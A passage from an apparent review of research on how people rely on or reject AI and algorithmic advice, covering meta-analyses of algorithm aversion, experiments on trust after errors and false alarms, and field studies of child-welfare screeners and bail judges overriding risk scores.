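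Serving soldiers using a more realistic tool may lean the other way. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a study called *Black Box Warfare*, which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of an AI system used in choosing targets. The summary reports strong algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The contrast with the cadets may reflect the stakes, since misidentifying a picture of an aircraft harms no one, while approving a strike may kill bystanders. An officer may reject a recommendation for that reason whether it comes from a person or an algorithm, so a rejection counts as algorithm aversion only if the officer would have accepted the same recommendation from a person.

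### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Two large reviews published in 2025 pooled experiments that compared responses to AI with responses to humans. Both express the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of individual responses, with positive values favouring AI. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of −0.50 means that about 69% of responses to the human are more favourable than the average response to the AI.

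Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 163 studies with some 82,000 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think it more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personal treatment. The average effect was 0.27, favouring AI, where both conditions held, and −0.50, favouring humans, everywhere else. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), their examples include fraud detection, where people tend to favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where people want someone to recognise what is particular about them.

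The theory explains many of the scattered results, but less well than the two averages suggest. According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders, rather than the participants in the experiments, rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how personal the task was. The results also varied in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, where the range expected to contain 80% of them ran from −0.14 to 0.67, even when both conditions held and eight extreme results were removed. Some tasks that meet both conditions can therefore still produce mild aversion.

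Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from about 76,000 people and found a small average aversion to AI (−0.21). The average was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards, according to their published analysis, *Descriptive Statistics*. In the later studies, people showed no aversion when judging how competent AI is (0.02), but they still showed some in their feelings about it (−0.17) and their behaviour towards it (−0.19). The newest study dates from 2023, so most of them measured reactions to systems much weaker than today's.

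The size of the effect depends heavily on which human the AI is compared with. It averaged −0.27 in studies that compared AI with an expert and 0.01 in studies that compared it with a non-expert. This fits with Logg's experiments, where the comparison was with other participants. Researchers can therefore partly determine whether they find aversion by choosing the human comparison. Aversion was also twice as strong when the same people judged both the AI and the human (−0.38) as when different people judged each (−0.19).

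Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but their separate comparisons give this only weak support. Aversion was not reliably smaller in field settings, with real incentives, or when researchers measured behaviour, and only 21 of the 440 results came from the field. The two reviews also disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people respond more favourably to robots than to software, while Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was strongest towards robots. The reviews classified studies differently and drew on different collections, and such choices can greatly affect an average.

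Many of the results in these averages would not count as algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which requires the algorithm to be at least as accurate as the human. In Zehnle's collection, 275 of the 440 results have no classification of how well the AI performed relative to the human, and in another 28 it performed worse. The average for those 28 was −0.53, but preferring the human was reasonable in those cases. When the AI performed better, the average was −0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

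Such figures can give an organisation that employs reviewers some idea of where staff may be reluctant to work with a new system. Zehnle and colleagues found above-average aversion in law and public safety (−0.45) and in social welfare (−0.40), and much less in business operations (−0.12). The figures also give reason to doubt that today's reviewers will start out as sceptical as the older literature implies.

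These studies cannot show how many errors human reviewers will catch, because two teams with the same attitude to AI may reject quite different outputs. Many of the participants were also judging AI as customers, patients or job applicants, and had no output to check. A patient may reasonably want a human doctor because their case feels unusual, but that preference is little evidence of whether a radiologist will notice a tumour that the software missed.

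## How the number, kind and timing of errors change reliance

Watching an algorithm err makes people less willing to use it, but the 2015 experiments did not vary how often the model failed or on which tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied both, using an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 American participants first saw ten attempts, each with a sketch of the diagram somebody wanted, the instruction that person had typed, and what the tool drew. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

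For each new diagram, participants then named the most they would pay to try the tool themselves, knowing that a successful diagram would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and wrote an instruction for the tool, and anyone who had bid less did not get a try. These rules give participants a reason to bid what they think a try is worth. If someone values a try at 30 cents, bidding 20 means missing out if the price is 25, and bidding 40 could mean paying 35.

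| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try if the tool kept succeeding at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is a rough estimate of the tool's value, calculated as 50 cents multiplied by the success rate that participants had seen. It leaves out dislike of gambling, the effort of writing an instruction and the risk of writing a bad one, all of which would lower bids. Still, the tool's estimated value fell by 20 cents between the top row and the bottom, while bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants reacted to errors, but only weakly to how many there were. They bid much less than a good tool was worth and slightly less than a poor one was worth.

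### Mistakes on easy tasks

AI systems often fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at ones people find hard. Anthis and colleagues found little sign that failures on simple diagrams put people off more than failures on complex ones, though they had expected this. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true difference could still be about 3 cents, which is roughly how much two extra failures lowered bids. Failures on simple diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

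Earlier studies gave good reason to expect a larger effect. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed people 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a product, each labelled "laptop" or "jacket". There were three versions of the labels, each with eight mistakes and therefore 73% accurate. People estimated the accuracy at 66% when the mistakes were on easy sentences, such as one asking for pockets and a hood. They estimated it at 73% when the mistakes were on difficult sentences, and at 78% when they were on sentences that could have described either product.

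Much of that difference probably comes from mistakes that people never noticed. Participants did not learn the right answers, and several wrote that they had agreed with the label when in doubt. Judging from their agreement rates, they rejected nearly all the wrong labels on easy sentences but accepted at least 47% on difficult sentences and 59% on ambiguous ones. In the diagram experiment, by contrast, everyone learned which attempts had failed. In ordinary use, errors on easy tasks may reduce reliance more mainly because people notice them.

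Visibility cannot be the whole explanation. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) told people directly whether ChatGPT had solved a maths problem, then asked how likely it was to solve another. Failure on an easy problem lowered expectations more than failure on a hard one. They estimated a gap of about 5 percentage points between the easiest and hardest problems they used. That gap would be worth 2.5 cents on a 50-cent reward, so the diagram experiment may have been too small to detect it, and the two results need not conflict.

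Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people judge AI as they would judge a person. Someone who fails at simple sums is probably bad at maths, so mistakes on easy problems are a good guide to a person's ability. They were a poor guide to the ability of the version of ChatGPT tested, which answered 82% of the problems correctly (people managed 67%) but was no more accurate on the problems people found easy than on the others.

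The same inference can lead people to rely on AI too much. In another of their experiments, 117 people repeatedly assigned problems to either a human or the AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. Some people seem to have inferred from the AI's success on hard problems that it must be good at easy ones too.

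How strange a mistake looks can also affect whether people use a system afterwards. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real failures by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were equally useless, but some were reasonable misunderstandings and others were far off the point. The unreasonable answers lowered parents' expectations of the chatbot by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen unreasonable answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so many parents turned down a good tool because of how its errors looked.

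The fact that an AI failed may affect people's judgment of it more than how easy the task was. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looks for people. Missing a person who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing one who was easy to see lowered it by about 12 more points.

### How far one error should move a user

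An error is evidence about a system, so none of these reactions is excessive in itself. Judging whether one is excessive requires an estimate of how much a sensible person would have changed their reliance after seeing the same errors.

Suppose a user believes that a system is right 95% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on 20 outputs, 19 right and 1 wrong. After one more error the tally is 19 right out of 21, so the estimate should fall to about 90%. In general, with *r* right and *w* wrong so far:

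estimated accuracy = r ÷ (r + w)

estimated accuracy after one more error = r ÷ (r + w + 1)

A correct output would have raised this user's estimate only from 95% to 95.2%. The error moves the estimate 19 times as far, and it takes 19 correct outputs in a row to bring it back to 95% (38 right out of 40). When a system is usually right, a user who keeps a careful tally of its results will therefore lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, a pattern people often treat as a quirk of human nature.

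How far a user's estimate of a system's accuracy should fall after an error depends on how much evidence the user started with. If an estimate of 95% rested on 200 outputs, one error should lower it only to 94.5%. If it came from a brochure that the user gave as much weight as two outputs, one error should lower it to 63%. A sharp reaction to a first mistake may therefore be sensible in a new user, but it would be hard to defend in someone who has had years of good results.

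Lower confidence in a system need not change what the user does. A user who is right 80% of the time alone should still prefer a system that is right 90% of the time, unless something about the particular case suggests otherwise. The harmful mistake in the 2015 experiments was switching to a forecaster who was even less accurate than the algorithm.

The calculation assumes that the system stays the same and that every error is equally informative. An error just after a software update, or on an unfamiliar type of case, may be a sign that the system's earlier record no longer applies, so it would justify a larger fall in reliance.

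By this standard, the participants in the diagram experiment did not overreact. Their bids fell from 54% of the 50-cent reward after one failure to 42% after five. Four extra failures should lower a person's bid by 12 percentage points if they give their earlier opinion of such tools as much weight as about 23 attempts. That weight is plausible for people who had already used AI, although bids are an imperfect measure of belief.

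### Recovery over repeated use

A user who works with a system every day sees many outputs, and an early error may have lasting effects. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports an experiment in which 88 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Students could check it against the tank levels and flow rates before accepting it, and the researchers had warned them to do so every time.

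Some students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. Their trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover fully. This is close to the 19 in the worked example, but the match is loose because students rated their trust on a ten-point scale, and only once every five faults.

The early failure changed students' behaviour for longer than it changed their trust. Students who had seen it checked 97% of the relevant readings throughout the session, compared with 92% for the other students. At the end, the aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 who had seen the early failure, 2 accepted the diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4%). The numbers are small, but one visible error may make people check more carefully even after they have come to trust the system again.

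Checking the readings did not always help. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, 5 had opened every reading they needed to reject it, and 4 of those 5 could not correctly recall what they had just looked at. An organisation that judged its reviewers' diligence by logging which screens they opened would have considered all five diligent.

A cluster of errors can also do lasting damage to trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed people 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence figure. The questions were fictional, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the truth. The confidence figure was a useful guide for most of the session, but after the tenth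 answer some participants saw a run of wrong answers, all with confidence figures of 70% or more.

| Confident errors in the run | Estimated change in bets | Average bet up to answer 40 | Average bet after answer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents |
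| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents |

One confident error had no clear effect on people's bets, but five lowered them by more than a cent. Further errors did not lower bets any more, and bets had not recovered by the end of the session. People's judgment still improved. After nine confident errors, they judged 72% of answers correctly up to the fortieth answer and 84% after it.

Some of this caution about high confidence was reasonable, because by the end a participant who had met five confident errors would have seen roughly 14 right and 5 wrong answers with confidence above 70%. However, the caution also lowered earnings. In the main experiment, participants who met five confident errors later earned about 4.0 cents per answer, compared with 5.2 cents for those who met none. Correct answers with misleadingly low confidence also reduced later earnings, to 4.2 cents, although they lowered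 bets less than confident errors did.

Distrust also spread to other types of question. When the confident errors were all in maths, people also bet less on trivia, and vice versa. Bets on the type without errors fell a little over half as much as bets on the type with them. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. In older experiments with target-detection aids, people whose aid had failed on easy targets also disagreed with it more on hard ones, and did worse as a result. A reviewer who catches a system making up a legal citation may therefore start rejecting its correct arithmetic.

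All these experiments lasted a single session or a few days, and participants could not get answers from another source. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the reaction to errors.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Many AI tools used in review raise flags, such as a code scanner that marks suspicious lines or a hospital system that marks a scan as urgent. These tools can raise false alarms or miss real problems. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which in Meyer's narrower sense is taking no action while the alarm is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance.

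Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two responses are separate. Their 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. A spoken alarm was meant to sound when the gauge left its safe range. For one group, the alarm sounded in 72 of 80 trials, and 32 of those were false alarms, but it never missed a real problem. For another, it gave no false alarms but stayed silent in 72 trials, 32 of which contained a real problem. Both alarms were wrong in 40% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

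Misses had only the predicted effect. Students whose alarm missed problems watched the gauge themselves, which made their tracking somewhat worse, and still reacted to a genuine alarm within about 0.4 seconds. Students whose alarm gave false warnings took 1.7 seconds to react to a genuine one. Even when the alarm was silent, they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they were checking the gauge unnecessarily. False alarms had damaged their trust in the whole device. The sensitivity (d′) of students with false alarms in detecting problems was 2.04, compared with 2.61 for students whose alarm missed problems and 3.03 for students with no alarm. With only eight students in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but students evidently detected problems less well with an alarm that often gave false warnings than with no alarm at all.

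Even so, students with the unreliable alarm reported a problem in 35% of the trials with a false alarm, while students with the other alarm overlooked only 5% of the problems that it missed. Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, also found that people adjusted only partly to the quality of a warning and kept responding to worthless ones to the end of the experiment. False alarms can therefore cause both over-rejection and over-acceptance in the same person, who is slow to act on good warnings but still follows some bad ones.

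The experiment by Dixon and colleagues makes misses look less dangerous than they usually are, because the screen flashed green or red after every trial and students soon found out about any problem they had overlooked. At work, a false alarm wastes someone's time and is obvious within minutes, but a missed problem often goes unnoticed. A radiologist whose tool fails to mark a tumour may not learn of it for a year, if at all, and has no reason in the meantime to stop trusting the tool when it marks nothing. Reviewers are therefore likely to become too suspicious of tools that flag too much and to stay too trusting of tools that flag too little.

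### Steady accuracy and missed failures

If errors keep people alert, people should be less prepared for an error when a system seldom makes one. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of research on automation bias, which also found that people followed more wrong advice from automation that was always highly accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied between high and low.

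The comparison in the review does not isolate the effect of variation, because automation that is sometimes poor makes more errors in total than automation that is always good, so its users also see more failures. In the experiment with the spacecraft aid, participants who saw a single early failure wrongly accepted the aid's diagnoses far less often later, which suggests that seeing a failure matters in its own right. Whether 5 or 20 correct diagnoses came before the final error made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that people grow steadily more careless with every success.

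A more accurate system can be the safer choice even when reviewers accept a larger share of its errors. Suppose reviewers accept 60% of the errors of a system that is wrong 1% of the time, and 20% of the errors of one that is wrong 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 outputs, 6 errors get past them with the accurate system and 20 with the poor one. However, reviewers of the accurate system contribute less, stopping 4 errors instead of 80. They also have few chances to practise, and people have difficulty spotting rare events in any case.

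Competing tasks also seem to be part of why people miss failures. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. The lapses appeared when people had other tasks at the same time, as most reviewers do.

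## Child-welfare screeners and judges who may override a risk score

Child-welfare screeners and judges can override a risk score, much as participants in laboratory experiments can override an algorithm. A participant who misjudges the algorithm loses a few cents, but an official's mistake can leave a child with a violent parent or keep a harmless person in jail. Officials usually know something about the case that the score leaves out, which gives them a legitimate reason to overrule it. It is hard to tell whether they overrule it in the right cases, because nobody sees what would have happened under a different decision.

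### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

When someone phones the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report suspected abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave screeners a statistical tool. It used county records about everyone connected with the report, such as past welfare contacts and criminal cases, to estimate the risk that the county would later remove each child from home and the risk that someone would report the child again. The tool converted these estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

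For a time, a fault in the tool's database queries returned zeros for parts of some families' histories, so the screen sometimes displayed the wrong score, though most scores were still right or close. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the score each family should have had, then compared families with similar displayed scores but different correct ones. Screeners who followed the displayed score would have investigated these families equally often. The data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch, excluding those the county must investigate by law.

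| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | around 30% |
| Mandatory flag, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory flag, shown by mistake | 57% |

Screeners used their own judgment rather than simply following the score. When the displayed score was too low, they investigated about twice as often as for other families with similar displayed scores. They also overruled 43% of mistaken mandatory flags, compared with 34% of all mandatory flags, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

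The screeners still accepted 57% of the mistaken flags. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway because of what the caller said, so the 43% they overruled is not an exact measure of how often they caught errors. Overruling a correct flag was not necessarily over-rejection either, since the score summarised a family's past and the screener had to judge a new allegation.

Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Except in the top band, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families whose displayed scores were correct. The comparison did not separate large errors from small ones, so the inflated scores may have been only slightly wrong. Screeners may also have preferred to investigate when in doubt. In a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges in Maryland showed the opposite tendency. When clerical mistakes produced wrong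 sentencing recommendations for violent offences, the judges tended to follow those that were too lenient and discount those that were too harsh.

### Did screeners detect the errors or ignore the score?

Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they were shown, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that screeners used other information to identify these families. But screeners who never looked at the score and went by the call and the records would have produced the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that screeners noticed the errors.

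The tool's arrival did change which families screeners investigated. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many as it can afford. But among families whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. This rise is puzzling if the displayed score had no effect. Perhaps the tool made screeners pay more attention to family history in general, or perhaps too few families had badly wrong scores for an effect to show.

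Investigators' later findings support the screeners' choices. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. This evidence covers only the families that screeners chose to investigate.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still open the original records, where the missing history was intact. Anyone who looked there could easily check for the error. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people who have always had a score would read the records as carefully, and this matters more as experienced staff retire.

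The Allegheny study shows that people can compensate when a tool is given bad data. It measured errors in the scores against the tool's own corrected scores, so it does not show that people can improve on a tool that is working properly.

### Using a score without following it

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county and measured what happened to the children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. Over 17 months, the researchers randomly assigned households to have their scores shown to the teams or hidden, in a trial that covered 4,681 children. The score again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home, mostly from the family's history with the agency. It did not use the new allegation, and the teams knew what information it used.

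The main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs. The researchers calculated it from statewide hospital records for every child, investigated or not, so it did not depend on what investigators found. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations. Admissions for injury fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%.

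The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. Children whom teams left alone after seeing a score later had fewer worrying hospital visits than those whom teams left alone without one. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. These effects would not have shown up in a measure of reliance based on how closely decisions tracked the score.

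Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. With the score available, the teams' notes mentioned siblings and custody more often, and used more words such as "new" and "prior". The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The teams also had a good reason not to investigate every child with a high score, because the score predicted how much danger a child was in and they still had to decide where a visit would help. The agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the past year, and another visit might have added little.

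The law ruled out directly testing whether the algorithm would have done better alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated this under assumptions that favoured the algorithm. They assumed that it would have selected the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation. They also assumed that any child the teams investigated but the algorithm would not have selected would have been no worse off without the investigation. Even so, the algorithm alone came out slightly worse than teams with the score, unless investigations had implausibly large benefits, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that teams did better with the score than without it, but much weaker evidence that teams with the score did better than the algorithm alone.

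### Race in child-welfare decisions

The Allegheny evidence on race suggests that human judgment helped somewhat. After the county adopted the tool, screeners investigated slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that the tool's own decisions would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. But the narrower gap in investigation rates does not prove that decisions improved, because it does not show which families needed a visit.

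In Colorado, having the score seems to have corrected a racial disparity in workers' decisions. Workers without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than other children with similar scores. When workers had the score, the gap nearly disappeared. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The workers also limited investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. Following the algorithm alone would have led to more such investigations, with no sign of greater benefit to those children.

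Overrides can also widen racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study of bail in Kentucky by the economist Alex Albright, in which judges overruled low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who made 37,855 such decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The law allowed the judges to consider only these two risks, known together as pretrial misconduct. Bail is an unusually good setting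 for measuring whether overrides improve decisions because everyone is supposed to be pursuing the same goal.

Judges departed from 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Departures towards detention were still more common than departures towards release, at roughly 100 versus 85 per 1,000 defendants, because the algorithm recommended detention in only about 16% of cases. Some of the departures towards detention may not have been deliberate, since the figures count a defendant as detained if the judge set bail and the defendant could not pay.

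Comparing a judge's record with the algorithm's is difficult because only released defendants can miss a court date or commit a new crime while free. The court eventually learns whether a judge was wrong to release someone against the algorithm's advice, but not whether a judge was wrong to detain someone the algorithm would have released. The comparison therefore requires an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

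Angelova and colleagues used the way the court assigned cases to estimate the misconduct rate for all defendants. Within a given shift, chance effectively determined which judge a defendant got, so all the judges saw similar people. If a judge had released everyone, that judge's cases would have shown the misconduct rate for all defendants. No judge was quite that lenient overall, but many came close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a straight line through the points, and read off the misconduct rate at 100% release. They repeated this for defendants below each of a series of risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at any release rate.

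They then calculated, for each judge:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants

Holding the release rate fixed matters because a strict judge and a lenient one may assess risk equally well and differ only in how much risk they accept. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 17% of those released commit misconduct. If releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have led to a misconduct rate of 14%, the judge's discretion added 3 percentage points to the rate.

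On average, the judges' discretion added 2.4 points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69% figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The main results are the same in the version Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

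The judges' overrides went badly, even compared with releasing everybody. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the people they detained would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%. That figure is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% would change it a lot, but there is no sign that the judges were detaining the most dangerous people.

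These conclusions depend heavily on the estimate for detained defendants. Angelova and colleagues could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they didn't use the random assignment of judges and allowed for anywhere from none to all of these defendants committing misconduct if released. A more cautious version of their method extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge and allows for the same full range among the remaining defendants. It still puts the share at 87% or more. Counting only new arrests, or weighting offences by their cost to society, also made little difference.

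### What the better judges do differently

About 10% of the judges improved on the algorithm. Luck does not seem to explain this, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second. To find out what set these judges apart, Angelova and colleagues classified a judge as low-skill if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was at least 90%, and high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group therefore probably includes some judges who were slightly worse than the algorithm. On average, though, the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

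The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often, so an organisation could not find its best reviewers by counting overrides. Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict skill either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

High-skill and low-skill judges differed mainly in how they used private information, meaning anything the judge could see that the algorithm did not take into account. They used the facts that the algorithm also had, such as criminal record and age, in similar ways. Low-skill judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact helps much in predicting risk. They were also more likely to release people despite warnings in the report that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to a victim. High-skill judges more often ordered drug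 treatment or supervision as a condition of release, while low-skill judges more often set bail. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, those in the high-skill group said they paid more attention to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

Low-skill judges also became stricter with unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for these defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. The algorithm had rated most of the additional detainees as low-risk, and most were non-white. The effect faded by the fourth shift, and misconduct did not noticeably fall.

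A reviewer therefore needs more than information that the system lacks. The judges all had such information, and most would have done better without it. In Meehl's example, a broken leg is a good reason to overrule a statistical prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because it settles whether they will go. A missing telephone number is weaker evidence, but a person can easily turn it into a story about someone who will run away. The Colorado teams had much better information. They knew about the new allegation, which was the most important fact in the case, and they knew that the algorithm didn't take it into account. They also discussed each family together, whereas the judges usually made up their minds from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

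### Trials and sentencing studies

Randomising whether a judge sees a risk assessment before deciding is another way round the problem of unseen outcomes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial that did this for cash bail decisions.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases with the score and 1,000 without it, and releases 800 people each time. Without the score, 120 of those released commit misconduct, and with it, 100 do. Because cases were assigned at random, each group contains about the same number of people who would commit misconduct if released. With the score, the judge must therefore have detained about 20 more of those people and about 20 fewer harmless ones. We don't need to know how many people in each group would commit misconduct if released, because that number cancels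 out when the groups are compared.

In the real trial, seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the score prevented some needlessly harsh decisions about women and led to stricter ones about high-risk men. Grimon and Mills note that the trial evaluated only one judge, which is a serious limitation when judges differ as much as they did in the mid-Atlantic city.

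Sentencing is harder to assess because judges may legitimately pursue several aims at once. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the introduction of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. They measured results across the whole system, so they didn't have to guess the outcome of each override, but they couldn't show which overrides helped. Judges responded to the scores, but the researchers found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment, partly because judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways.

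In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report that judges were consistently lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. These overrides were mistakes as forecasts, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence unjust. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, a US legal advocacy group, the researchers also found that full compliance would have widened the disparities by race and age. Whether these judges rejected good advice too often depends on what sentences are for.

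*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. It also finds large gaps in what is known about how judges respond to them.

### Feedback and blame

Judges may learn from the newspaper that they released the wrong person (a visible mistake), but they will never have proof that they jailed someone harmless (a silent mistake). Judges who learn only from visible mistakes will tend to become stricter, whether or not their decisions improve.

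Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges the characteristics of people they released who then committed misconduct. This could help judges learn which private information matters, but only if they also hear about the people who stayed out of trouble. A judge who is told that six of last month's ten offenders were homeless will probably start detaining homeless people, even if 60% of all the people released were homeless. Hearing only about failures could encourage the same overreaction that low-skill judges showed after a violent case.

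Judges can also use an algorithm differently when they are blamed for only one kind of error. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright thinks this may be because recommendations change how much blame a judge risks. If the defendant commits a crime, judges can point to the recommendation only if they followed it.

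Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. An auditor who measured only how often judges agreed with the algorithm's warnings could mistake the increase for greater care under public scrutiny.

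## Radiologists and physicians shown wrong AI findings

Researchers can test doctors on old cases whose diagnosis is already settled, whereas nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers can also choose when the AI's advice will be wrong. In these experiments, doctors have given good AI advice too little weight and have also followed bad advice.

### Chest X-rays read with and without AI

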